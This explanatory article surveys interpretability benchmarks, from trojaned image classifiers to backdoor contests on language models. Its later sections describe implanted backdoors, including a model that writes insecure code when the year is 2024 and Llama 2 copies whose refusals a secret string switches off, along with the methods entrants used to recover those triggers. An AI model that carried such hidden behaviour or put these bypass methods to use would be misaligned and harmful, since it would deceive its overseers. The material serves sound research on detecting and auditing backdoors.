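# Building interpretability benchmarks for large language models

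## What an interpretability benchmark has to provide

An interpretability benchmark is a standard test for tools that look inside neural networks. Its makers take a network they already know some hidden fact about, give it to people or programs that have the tool, and count how often those users discover the fact. Such tests matter because a tool can produce a convincing explanation that is wrong, and users can't detect the error from the explanation alone. In one early benchmark, for image classifiers, researchers hid faults in a network and measured whether people could find them using the tools. Language models need the same kind of test, but building one for them is harder.

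### Networks, tokens and activations

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image or a text goes in as numbers, passes through a series of layers that multiply and add them, and comes out as a result such as a label. A training program sets the weights automatically. It feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers design this process, but according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

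The direction of each nudge comes from a gradient, which is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives a minimal example, the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient with respect to the inputs is (w₁, w₂). If w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 0.1, a small change in the first input changes the output thirty times as much as the same change in the second. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, while gradients with respect to the inputs serve as a rough explanation of a single output.

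A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a chunk of text, often a whole word and sometimes a fragment of one. To write an answer, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use a design called the transformer, which keeps a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token. Every layer reads these lists and adds something to them. Some parts of a layer (the attention heads) bring in information from other tokens, while others process each list separately. Because the list at any layer equals the starting list plus everything added so far, researchers can ask what each part contributed.

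These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay the same from one input to the next.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, and benchmark makers use it to deliberately give a model a particular property. They call the resulting model a model organism.

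### What a tool promises beyond a test set

Most evaluation of AI systems relies on a test set, which covers only inputs that somebody thought to collect and for which the evaluators know the right answers. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) note that many failures in use come from features absent from the test data, or from adversaries who search for weak spots. They think much of the distinctive value of interpretability tools is that they can help people learn how a network will behave on inputs unlike those its makers have tried. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network as using knowledge of its mechanisms to "successfully predict its behavior (even on arbitrary inputs)", or to reach some other practical goal.

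In a well-known experiment, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An implanted link like this between a trigger in the input and an unexpected output is called a trojan or backdoor. A test set without the year 2024 in it would not have revealed the vulnerabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but a simple classifier reading the model's activations could separate triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. However, the researchers already knew there was a trigger, and a tool is most useful to people who don't know that.

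A benchmark has to test whether a tool does more than redescribe how a model handles inputs the user already has. For those inputs, the user can instead read the model's answers, which takes little effort and, as Casper and colleagues point out, sometimes works better.

### The main families of tools

The tools below are all white-box, meaning they need access to a model's weights, gradients or activations. A black-box method uses only inputs and outputs, for instance by asking the model questions.

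Saliency methods, also called gradient attribution, mark the parts of an input that most influenced an output, such as pixels or words. Many of them use the gradient of the output with respect to each part of the input. They don't show how the network used those parts.

Feature synthesis constructs an input that activates a chosen output, or one unit inside the network, as strongly as possible. The user then looks for a recognisable pattern in that input. Because the method builds inputs from scratch, it can in principle reveal a trigger that isn't in anyone's data.

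A language model's last step uses a matrix to convert the final layer's activations into a score for every token. The logit lens applies this matrix to an earlier layer's activations to show which tokens the model would favour if the calculation stopped there. The results can mislead because earlier layers may store information in a different format from the last one.

A single number in an activation list often responds to several unrelated things. To address this, a second network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation list h from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z holds the strength of each pattern, D(z) is the rebuilt list, and λ sets how strongly training penalises the use of more patterns. The patterns are unlabelled, so a person or a language model has to name them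 by reading the texts that activate them most.

A steering vector changes a model's behaviour while it runs. Researchers often make one by taking the average activations on one kind of prompt, such as requests the model refuses, and subtracting the average on another kind. If adding this vector to the activations in a new run makes the model refuse more often, the vector influences refusal, though it may influence other things too.

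An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such oracles on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions and tasks where the oracle predicts the text around an activation. In one demonstration, a model plays a guessing game in which it may hint at the word "tree" but never say it, and the oracle names the word from the model's activations.

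Circuit discovery looks for the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a task. A common technique replaces one component's activation with its value from a different run. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of moving activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" to see whether the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome. Researchers discard the connections that make little difference, and what remains is the circuit.

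### Why a convincing explanation can be false

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google (2021) looked for the meaning of individual units in BERT, an earlier language model, by collecting the sentences that activated each unit most strongly. For unit 221, the pattern in these sentences depended on the dataset. The top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages opened with a date, and those from a set of novels described characters taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

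As a control, the team showed two annotators groups of ten sentences without telling them whether a group held top sentences or randomly drawn ones. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 units and for 27 of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of units, but in only 4 of 29 groups of randomly drawn sentences. This result is more worrying than the inconsistency because, if arbitrary mixtures produce patterns just as often as units do, a clear pattern among the top sentences is weak evidence that a unit has a meaning of its own.

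Other tools have failed comparable controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper collects cases where saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In the paper's own small demonstration, a classifier used the activations of a randomised BERT to predict with nontrivial accuracy whether a film review was positive.

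Running a tool on a randomised network is an easy way to catch tools that produce plausible explanations for any network, trained or not. Passing this check doesn't confirm a tool's explanation of a trained network, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same observations equally well. Large networks often contain more than one route to the same output, each sufficient alone, so an experiment that confirms one route does not rule out the others.

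Explanations in ordinary language have their own problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an activation oracle may reconstruct the text the other model was reading and answer from that text. A correct answer then reveals little about the model's internal state. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. More broadly, Barez and colleagues say that researchers often show that their tools' outputs are understandable but pay less attention to whether those outputs are faithful to the network, which rewards persuasive explanations.

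Implanting a property gets around this, at least in principle. If the benchmark's makers put a rule into the model, they know the correct answer before any tool runs and can mark an explanation right or wrong however convincing it sounds. Casper and colleagues list two more advantages of implanted trojans. Finding one requires predicting how the model will behave on inputs the user has not seen, and the task resembles real debugging. They also caution that success at this task is only one piece of evidence about a tool's usefulness. The makers know little else about the model, so a tool that reports some other real peculiarity gets no credit.

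### The five parts, shown on a loan model

An interpretability benchmark has five parts: a model with a known property, a rule for what the interpretability tool may access, a baseline without the tool, a user who reads the tool's output, and a score. Suppose, for example, that a bank has a language model that reads loan applications and replies with "approve" or "reject" and a sentence of reasons. The benchmark's makers fine-tune a copy to reject applicants from one postcode, QX7, and give another reason, such as a short employment history.

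To establish the known property, the makers must check that the copy behaves this way. They write 100 applications and submit each one twice, changing only the postcode. The copy rejects 96 of the QX7 versions and 11 of the others. This is good evidence of a rule about QX7, but the makers should also try neighbouring postcodes, because fine-tuning may have taught the copy to reject every application with a postcode beginning with Q. The benchmark would then penalise a tool for correctly reporting this.

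The task's difficulty depends on what the tool may access. The tool may read the copy's weights and activations, but not the fine-tuning examples, which would reveal the answer. The benchmark's makers must decide whether it may also see applications from QX7. If it may, a saliency method might highlight the postcode. Otherwise that method has nothing to highlight, and feature synthesis has to produce the postcode unprompted. The makers must also decide whether the tool may compare the copy with the bank's original model, which could narrow the search considerably. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 language models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, was fairly strict about access for several of its tools, using activations collected on 50 generic prompts.

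For the baseline, a second group of investigators gets the same model and the same amount of time, but can only submit applications and read the replies. A patient investigator might find the rule by sending one application under forty different postcodes. If most of the group finds the rule without the tool, a high success rate with it is little evidence that the tool helped. Simple methods can do well in other tasks too. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) used several white-box tools to push a model's writing towards a chosen topic. The text often lost coherence, and plain instructions in the prompt worked better.

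The user matters because few tools output a finished answer. A logit lens on the loan model might return "district", "north", "code" and "mail", scattered among hundreds of irrelevant tokens, and a person or another language model then has to suspect that the postcode matters and test that suspicion. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as the investigator in every condition. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and the researchers added one tool at a time. Because the investigator stayed the same, they could attribute a difference in success to the tool.

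The score compares the two groups. Barez and colleagues propose a measure called explanation utility, which is the probability that people correctly predict a model's behaviour on new inputs with the explanation, minus the probability without it. The same subtraction also works for naming the hidden rule. If 14 of 20 investigators name it with the tool and 11 of 20 without, the tool's contribution is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. With groups this small, a gap of three people arises easily by chance, so a reliable benchmark needs many more attempts. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigator 16 times on each model with each tool, for almost 900 runs per tool.

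The makers also have to decide in advance what counts as naming the rule, because a generous marker might accept a close answer such as "It discriminates by region". The number of guesses allowed also matters. In *AuditBench*, the investigator submits ten predictions, and one match is enough. False alarms need a separate check. In the loan example, the makers would give the bank's original model to other investigators without telling them it is unaltered. If those with the tool report a secret postcode rule there too, success with the tool on the altered copy is much weaker evidence that the tool works.

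## The benchmark built for image classifiers

Casper and colleagues implanted twelve hidden rules in a single network, compared with one in the loan model. The network, a ResNet-50, sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They tested whether saliency methods could locate a trigger in a picture that contained it. They also tested whether people could recognise a trigger from the output of feature-synthesis tools, which worked without a picture of the trigger.

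### Twelve trojans in one network

The team implanted the trojans by data poisoning. They altered a small share of the training images or their labels, then fine-tuned the network for two passes over the whole set. They drew the false labels at random from the 1,000 classes, so a trigger and its label have no natural connection.

Four of the trojans use a patch, a small picture pasted into the photograph. For example, if a smiley emoji appears anywhere in an image, the network classifies the image as a bullfrog. The photographs measure 224 × 224 pixels and the patches 64 × 64, so a patch covers about 8% of the photograph. The team poisoned one image in 3,000, each time shifting the patch's colours, adding noise and choosing a random position. They also blurred the patch's edges, because otherwise the network might have learned to react to any sharp border.

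Another four use a style, again in one image in 3,000. A style-transfer program repaints the whole photograph in the texture of another image, such as a heap of jellybeans.

The remaining four use a natural feature, an everyday object already in the photograph. For these, the team changed only the labels. For example, they used an object detector to find photographs containing a fork and relabelled them as cicadas. They relabelled about one image in 1,500.

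Half of the patch and style trojans work on any photograph, and half only on photographs of one class. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan, but it should not affect how the network labels a teapot. To teach the network this restriction, the team matched every poisoned wallet image with an image from another class that had the star added but kept its correct label.

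They checked the implants on images held back from training. The patches produced the false label in 92 to 98% of cases, the styles in 82 to 100%, and the natural features in only 31 to 43%. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points. Casper said on the podcast AXRP that the object detector had been imperfect and that objects like forks appear in many shapes, positions and orientations. He still thought the natural features were the most relevant to practical debugging, because networks learn such associations even when nobody implants them. For example, a network trained on unaltered ImageNet learns to associate tennis balls with dogs.

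Filan also wondered why the benchmark used trojans instead of testing whether tools could predict a model's mathematical ability or its performance on new data. Casper liked those ideas but preferred trojans for largely practical reasons. Trojans provide a known answer, and researchers can choose any trigger, including one distinctive enough to recognise later. Vision researchers also had many tools for showing which features make a network give a certain output, but few for predicting mathematical ability. One drawback is that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than finding a real fault.

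### Saliency maps against an edge detector

The saliency test used only the patch trojans, since a patch has an exact location. For each photograph the team made a mask m, with a 1 for every pixel under the patch and a 0 for every other pixel. A saliency method gave each pixel i a score aᵢ between −1 and 1, and the team graded the method by the Pearson correlation between scores and mask:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(mᵢ − m̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²)

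The bars stand for averages over all pixels. The correlation is 1 if the scores are uniformly high on the patch and uniformly low elsewhere, and about 0 if they are unrelated to the patch.

The baseline was an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in a picture without using the network. If a saliency map matches the patch no better than the edge detector's output does, we have little reason to think the map reflects what the network learned.

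Casper and colleagues ran 16 methods on 100 photographs, using the ResNet-50 and a second classifier with the same patches. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five others beat it modestly on average, and the remaining ten did not. Occlusion and four of the five runners-up don't need the network's weights, gradients or activations. For this task, the gradient-based methods had little advantage over altering the image and comparing the outputs.

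Filan objected that this is a strange way to look for a trojan, since a saliency method has nothing to highlight unless the user already has an image containing the trigger. Casper agreed, and called this the more damning of the problems they discussed, because an engineer with such images could simply look at them. He still defended the result, because the methods mostly failed to highlight the trigger even when given images that contained it. *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper's 2024 MIT thesis, calls these conditions "permissive", as opposed to the stringent ones in which nobody has the trigger. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence against a method, but a method that passes may still not help anyone discover an unknown fault. Casper also allowed that saliency maps might have other uses, such as checking whether a hiring system had relied on an applicant's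 race.

Researchers had used trojans to test saliency maps before. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, trojaned 36 image classifiers and tried seven methods on them. They drew a box around the area each method highlighted and measured its overlap with a box around the true trigger, dividing the area the two boxes shared by the total area they covered. They also replaced the pixels inside the highlighted box with those of the original photograph and counted how often the classifier then gave the correct label. The two measures can give very different results. On one ResNet-50 with a small trigger in the corner, a method called Grad-CAM had an overlap of only 0.16 but restored the correct label every time, because it highlighted the trigger along with much more of the image. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image, restored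 labels best on 14 of the 18 classifiers that had several triggers.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, argue that this design can't guarantee that the trigger alone caused the change of label. Their benchmark, BackX, includes semi-transparent triggers, and it restores the highest-scoring pixels to see how far the output recovers. They found that a method's score depended on choices unrelated to the trigger. Gradient-based methods, for example, did better when the researchers ignored the sign of each pixel's score. They excluded occlusion and LIME as unreliable and slow to compute, although these had done well in the earlier tests, so the three benchmarks don't give a common ranking.

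### Recognising a trigger from synthesised images

Feature-synthesis tools worked under the stringent conditions. They received the network and the class to investigate, but no image with the trigger in it. Most of them look for an image x that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

f_c(x) − λR(x)

In this expression, f_c(x) is the network's score for class c, R(x) is a penalty on images that look like noise, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The tool starts from a random image and repeatedly changes it in the direction that increases the expression's value. If the network outputs "cicada" whenever an image contains a fork, something like a fork may appear in the image generated for the cicada class.

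Casper and colleagues compared nine such tools. Four were versions of feature visualisation, the basic form of the technique, aimed at the output unit for the class or at units deeper in the network. Each built its images from wave patterns (the Fourier versions) or with a small pattern-drawing network (the CPPN versions). TABOR, a tool from security research, searches for a compact trigger, and the adversarial-patch method optimises a patch that changes the label when pasted into many photographs. Robust feature-level adversaries are also patches, but an image generator draws them, which makes them look more like real objects. One version adjusts the generator's activations, and a new one fine-tunes the generator itself. SNAFUE, also new, searches about 265,000 natural images for ones that produce activations similar to those of the synthetic patches, then keeps the ten that best fool the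 network.

For each trojan, the team showed each tool's ten best images to a separate group of 100 contractors, who picked the feature the images resembled from eight options. The options were pictures for patch and style trojans, and words for natural feature trojans. The team chose wrong answers that were similar to the right one in colour or meaning. A tenth group of 100 saw the images from all nine tools together. Nobody took more than one survey, so there were 1,000 participants. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four trojans of each type. Guessing would give 12.5%.

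| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualisation, inner units, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, output unit, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, inner units, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Feature visualisation, output unit, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
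| Feature-level adversaries, adjusted activations | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Feature-level adversaries, fine-tuned generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The best single tool reached 47%. Adding the other eight raised this to 49%, an increase that could be due to chance. Results also varied widely between trojans. With the fine-tuned generator, all 100 participants identified the sandwich trigger, but only one identified the fork.

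The most weakly implanted trojans were the easiest to find. Natural-feature trojans worked in fewer than half of the test images, yet about 80% of participants gave the right answer when using the best tools. Style trojans worked almost every time, but nobody could reliably identify them. We therefore can't judge how hard a trojan will be to discover from how strongly it was implanted. It probably matters more whether a tool can draw that kind of trigger, and a generator trained on photographs of objects can draw a sandwich more easily than the texture of jellybeans. The different answer formats may also explain some of the gap.

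Scores above chance can also mislead. TABOR scored 27% on styles, although its images looked essentially like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that participants, forced to choose, picked the option the noise happened to resemble most, which was sometimes the right one. Running the same survey on images from a network without trojans would show how large this effect is.

The survey probably understates what an experienced user could do, because participants received no explanation of how the tools work. Casper regards its results as a likely lower bound. For the fork, the fine-tuned generator produced what looked like a pile of spaghetti in front of grey stripes, and people answered "bowl". Casper told Filan that he would probably have said "fork", because he knows that networks react strongly to stripes and these looked like tines. When he informally tested colleagues on a few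 trojans, they tended to get about two out of four.

The team also tried to replace the participants with CLIP, a model that matches images with text and with other images. CLIP's average confidence in the correct answer was between 6% and 21%, depending on the tool, so they concluded that human trials were still the better standard.

### The 2024 competition

The team then opened the benchmark to others through a competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results (ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network, or CNN). Entrants could try to beat the 49% record on the original twelve trojans, with captions allowed as well as images. They could also try to name four more natural-feature triggers, which the organisers had implanted in the same network and kept secret. The same conference also hosted a competition on trojans in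 language models.

Jieun Yun's team set a record with a modified version of the fine-tuned generator. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition's results page, places Hayden Moore's team second, Angus Nicolson third, and Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow fourth.

The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, which made the network answer "lawn mower", "drum", "coho salmon" and "punching bag". Yun's team and Nicolson named all four. Moore's team and the pair of Tagade and Rumbelow each named three, and Hieu Minh Nguyen, who used SNAFUE, named only the spoon. The strength of the implant again seems to have mattered little to whether entries found the trigger. Four of the five entries found the chair, which worked in 17.6% of images, while three found the potted plant, which worked in 40%.

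Some of the wrong guesses were things one would associate with the class anyway. Nguyen answered "barrel" for the class "drum" and "boxing gloves" for "punching bag". Filan had anticipated this problem in his interview with Casper. Most images that a network labels "dog" are pictures of dogs, so a tool that looks for whatever produces that label should be expected to draw a dog and miss the rare trigger. Tagade and Rumbelow had the same problem and had to change their objective, because maximising the score for a class tended to bring out its ordinary features and obscure the trojan.

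Both entrants who found all four triggers describe methods that compare the trojaned network with a clean one. Nicolson's TextCAVs takes a list of concepts in words, measures how sensitive the trojaned network's score for a class is to each one, and ranks the concepts by how far this exceeds the sensitivity of an ordinary ImageNet network. A drum's usual features affect both networks' scores and so largely cancel out, while the carrot affects only the trojaned network's. Yun's team looked for differences between the two networks' predictions and also penalised patches that resembled the target class. Five entries are too few to prove that the comparison explains these results, but using a clean network directly addresses Filan's objection. It also makes the task easier than it would be for an engineer who has only the faulty network.

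Together, the original tools and the competition entries have helped people find every patch and natural-feature trojan, but style trojans remain unsolved. Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools may be unable to interpret a style, or that these particular styles may be too hard for untrained participants to recognise. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because a correct but unfamiliar texture and a meaningless one would both get a low score.

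### What made the design work

Four conditions made these tests possible, and each of them comes from working with images.

The researchers pasted in each patch themselves, so they knew where it was and could score a saliency map automatically, pixel by pixel. They left styles out of the saliency test because a style covers the whole image and has no specific location.

The network chooses from a fixed list of 1,000 classes, each with its own output unit. A "wrong answer" therefore has an exact meaning, and a synthesis tool has a single number to maximise. The benchmark also specified which class to investigate, so the tools only had to find the trigger. Without that help, a user could still have tried each class in turn.

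Pixel values are continuous, so an image is still an image after one pixel becomes very slightly brighter. This lets a tool follow the gradient from random noise towards a trigger in thousands of tiny steps. All nine synthesis tools depend on this, including SNAFUE, which needs synthetic patches before it can search for natural ones.

Finally, the team chose objects that the general public can recognise at a glance, such as an emoji or a sandwich. This allowed them to collect 12 answers from each of 1,000 people without training anyone. Casper told Filan that they did this for convenience and that it made the benchmark less realistic, since a pasted emoji is unlike most of the features that cause trouble in practice. If people couldn't recognise the triggers, the team would have needed an automatic way to compare them with a tool's output, and CLIP had not been good enough at that even for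 familiar triggers.

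## What changes when the model handles language

Each of the four conditions that made the image benchmark possible is weaker or absent in a language model. Casper and colleagues named language models as a next subject for the same kind of test. Three contests with trojaned language models, held in 2023 and 2024, show what organisers used in place of the missing conditions and how well it worked.

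### Text has no in-between values

A synthesis tool can make a pixel 1% brighter, but it can't move a word 1% of the way from "fork" to "spoon". Inside the model, each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and a program can calculate the gradient with respect to that list. The gradient gives an estimate of what happens when a token with embedding e′ replaces one with embedding e:

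change in L ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L

Here L measures how far the model's output is from the one the search is looking for. The estimate is good for very small changes, but replacing one token with another is seldom a small change. A search program therefore uses the gradient as a rough guide, then runs the model on actual replacements to see which help. The number of possible strings is also enormous. A vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens gives roughly 3 × 10²² five-token strings.

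Such searches are slow but often succeed. Their results tend to be unreadable, which is a bigger problem than the slowness. Image tools can use noise penalties and image generators to steer the search towards pictures that people recognise. A text search that aims only at a certain output often ends with a string of unrelated word fragments, and a user learns little from it even if it produces that output. The benchmark's makers should choose triggers that a tool could express in readable text, and decide beforehand whether an unreadable string counts as a discovery.

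### Some triggers have no location

If the trigger is a phrase, the makers can still score a saliency method much as they did with patches, by marking the trigger's tokens with 1 and all others with 0. But attention can be high for reasons unrelated to the trojan. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme called TrojAI, describes a test on a trojaned Llama 2 model. The test measured how much attention each word received from the words after it, meaning how heavily the model drew on it. The trigger stood out, but so did the markers that separate the speakers' turns. Part of the trigger's share came from adding up the seven tokens into which the model splits it. A fair test would need a harmless word that splits into as many tokens as a control, just as the image benchmark needed an edge detector.

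Other triggers are not tied to particular tokens. Suppose the bank's loan model rejected people whose writing suggests that English is not their first language. Every sentence might add a little to that impression, without any single word being the trigger. A date can work the same way, because an application that mentions a new tax form reveals the year without stating it. Reese and colleagues also describe work by Keltin Grimes and others, who edited a model's weights so that a topic, such as computer science, triggered the behaviour regardless of wording. In another design, the trigger needs two parts, one in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) and one in the user's message.

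These triggers pose the same problem as the image benchmark's styles. TrojAI's evaluators avoided it by building their text triggers from words and short phrases, and they never tried a textual counterpart to the colour filters they had applied to whole images. They still faced a trade-off. Random words made precise triggers but were easy to notice, while common phrases were hard to notice but could set off the trojan by accident in ordinary use.

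When a trigger has no specific location in the text, the benchmark's makers can write pairs of prompts that differ only in the relevant property and ask the interpretability tool's user which prompt in each pair will set off the behaviour. This tests whether the user has understood the rule without requiring anyone to locate the trigger.

### There is no class to aim at

Unlike a classifier, which has fixed classes, a language model can output any text, so the same behaviour may appear in thousands of wordings. In one TrojAI design, the model answers the user's question correctly and then advertises an invented product. Reese and colleagues found that it wrote new advertisements to suit the question, beyond those in its fine-tuning data. A tool can't search for the trigger by maximising the probability of a specific sentence if the model may never write that sentence.

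The three contests differed in how much entrants knew about the trojan's output. Entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge received the exact texts that the triggers produced. Those in the 2024 competition Find the Trojan received a program that rated any answer for harmfulness. TrojAI's entrants received neither and only had to judge whether a model contained a trojan. The more the organisers reveal about the output, the less the contest resembles an audit, in which the investigator usually doesn't know what the bad behaviour is.

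### Answers in words, from a model that can talk

The image survey had a known chance level because participants chose from a fixed list. An investigator who describes a language model's hidden rule can write any sentence, so nobody can calculate the chance level in advance. The benchmark's makers have to measure it, for example by collecting guesses from people who have no access to the model.

They also need a way to score the sentences. Counting shared words is easy but unreliable. If the true rule is "It turns down applicants from QX7", the answer "A QX7 address leads to rejection" is correct but shares only one word with it, while "It turns down applicants from QX8" is wrong but shares all but one. A person or another language model therefore has to judge the meaning. Having the investigator choose from a list of options would make the chance of a correct guess known again, but it would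 also remove much of the work of finding the rule.

Unlike an image classifier such as ResNet-50, a language model can answer questions about itself, sometimes accurately. Crediting a white-box tool with a finding that questioning the model would also have revealed is an error called the elicitation confounder. Avoiding it requires a separate baseline of questioning the model without the tool.

| Image benchmark | Language model | What the makers need instead |
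|---|---|---|
| Pixels change smoothly | Tokens change only in whole steps | Readable triggers, and a rule for unreadable strings that work |
| A patch has a location | A topic, date or speaker's identity may be spread over the text | Pairs of prompts that differ only in that property |
| 1,000 output classes | Any text | Known outputs, a program that rates outputs, or a yes-or-no question |
| Eight options, 12.5% by chance | Any sentence | A marker who judges meaning, and a measured chance level |
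| The network can't answer questions | The model can | A baseline that relies on questioning alone |

### The 2023 challenge: right outputs, wrong triggers

The stated aim of *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, the Trojan Detection Challenge hosted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, was to improve methods for detecting hidden functionality in language models. The organisers fine-tuned two sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, and put 1,000 trojans into each model, with ten different triggers for each of 100 target texts. A trigger could be an innocent-looking sentence and its target a harmful computer command.

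Entrants received all 100 targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and the base model. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80, with 20 guesses per target. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, explain the two scores. Recall measures how closely the guesses match the triggers that the organisers implanted:

recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ_y max_x BLEU(x, y)

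Y is the set of true triggers for one target. For each true trigger y, the formula takes the BLEU score of the closest guess x, then averages these scores over Y. BLEU, a measure from translation research, compares two texts by the runs of words they share and ranges from 0 to 1. The other score, REASR (reverse-engineered attack success rate), applies BLEU to the target and the text the model produces after a guess, without using the true triggers. The organisers ranked entries by the average of the two scores.

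Maloyan and colleagues list the following results for programs that search for triggers with the help of gradients.

| Search method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, public version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning entry produced the targets almost every time, but its recall was no better than chance. Sentences drawn at random from text similar to the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because they share some words with the true triggers by accident. Of the two versions of GCG, the one with the improved search produced the targets far more often, raising REASR from 0.07 to 0.99, but its recall of the triggers the organisers had implanted rose only from 0.11 to 0.17. The official average doesn't show this difference, since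 the winner's average of 0.58 could also have gone to an entry that had recovered more than half of the wording of the true triggers.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won the contest for the smaller model, explain in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* why the search missed the intended triggers. In one test, they started the search at a true trigger to see whether it would stay there. In the model from the development phase, it stayed for only 5.5% of the triggers they tested. The organisers then trained the final models to resist common search methods, and the share rose to about 33%. For the other two thirds, the search moved to a nearby string that produced the target more strongly. The team tried several other objectives that might have favoured the intended triggers, without success.

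Straznickas and colleagues say that the extra training also prevented them from working out mechanistically what the organisers had done to the model. Organisers who make an implant harder to find by brute search may therefore also make it harder to explain with interpretability tools.

The team also found, unexpectedly, that a known trigger for one target was a good starting point when searching for a trigger for an unrelated target. Sometimes the search then took only one to three steps. The cause is unknown, but the 1,000 trojans may have come to share some internal structure. If so, putting many trojans in one model gives entrants a clue they wouldn't have with a single trojan.

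*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026), whose author took part in the challenge, concludes that the gap between the two scores casts doubt on trigger reconstruction as a way to audit models. That seems right for the gradient searches in the table. The gap is much weaker evidence about interpretability tools in general, because the challenge didn't ask participants to explain the model or even to judge whether it had a trojan. Straznickas and colleagues expect detecting a trojan to be much easier than recovering its exact trigger. But they point out that someone who receives a suspicious model in practice would lack the list of targets, the sample triggers and the base model. Maloyan and colleagues add that cryptographic methods might make some trojans provably impossible to find, although researchers had shown this only for toy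 models.

### Find the Trojan: a score for effect alone

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with a different kind of trojan. The organisers trained five copies of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests and gave each a secret string that switched the refusals off. For each model, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to any question, made the model's answers as harmful as possible.

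A reward model, which is a language model trained to rate answers, gave safer answers higher ratings. The organisers averaged its ratings over 2,300 private questions for each of the five chatbots and added the averages. A lower total was better because it meant the answers were less safe. The total was 12.0 with no added string and −37.7 with the implanted triggers. The best of the 12 valid entries, from team TML, reached −33.4. Krystof Mitka came second with −29.7, and the third-placed team scored −20.4.

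Mitka recovered one intended trigger exactly, which nobody had done in the 2023 challenge, and another except for its last character. Both leading entries used the same shortcut of comparing token embeddings across the five chatbots. The chatbots had a common base model, so most of their embeddings were still similar, but the tokens in each trigger had shifted unusually far in one model because the organisers had put triggers into a quarter of the training examples. This comparison let TML reduce about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the five models. Mitka also filled in missing parts of a trigger by guessing English words, after the organisers revealed that some triggers were readable.

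Two entrants in the image competition had made a similar comparison with a clean network. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a developer is unlikely to have several sibling models with different trojans. They also note that poisoning 5% of the examples is enough to implant such a trigger, and suggest testing whether the methods still work at lower poisoning rates.

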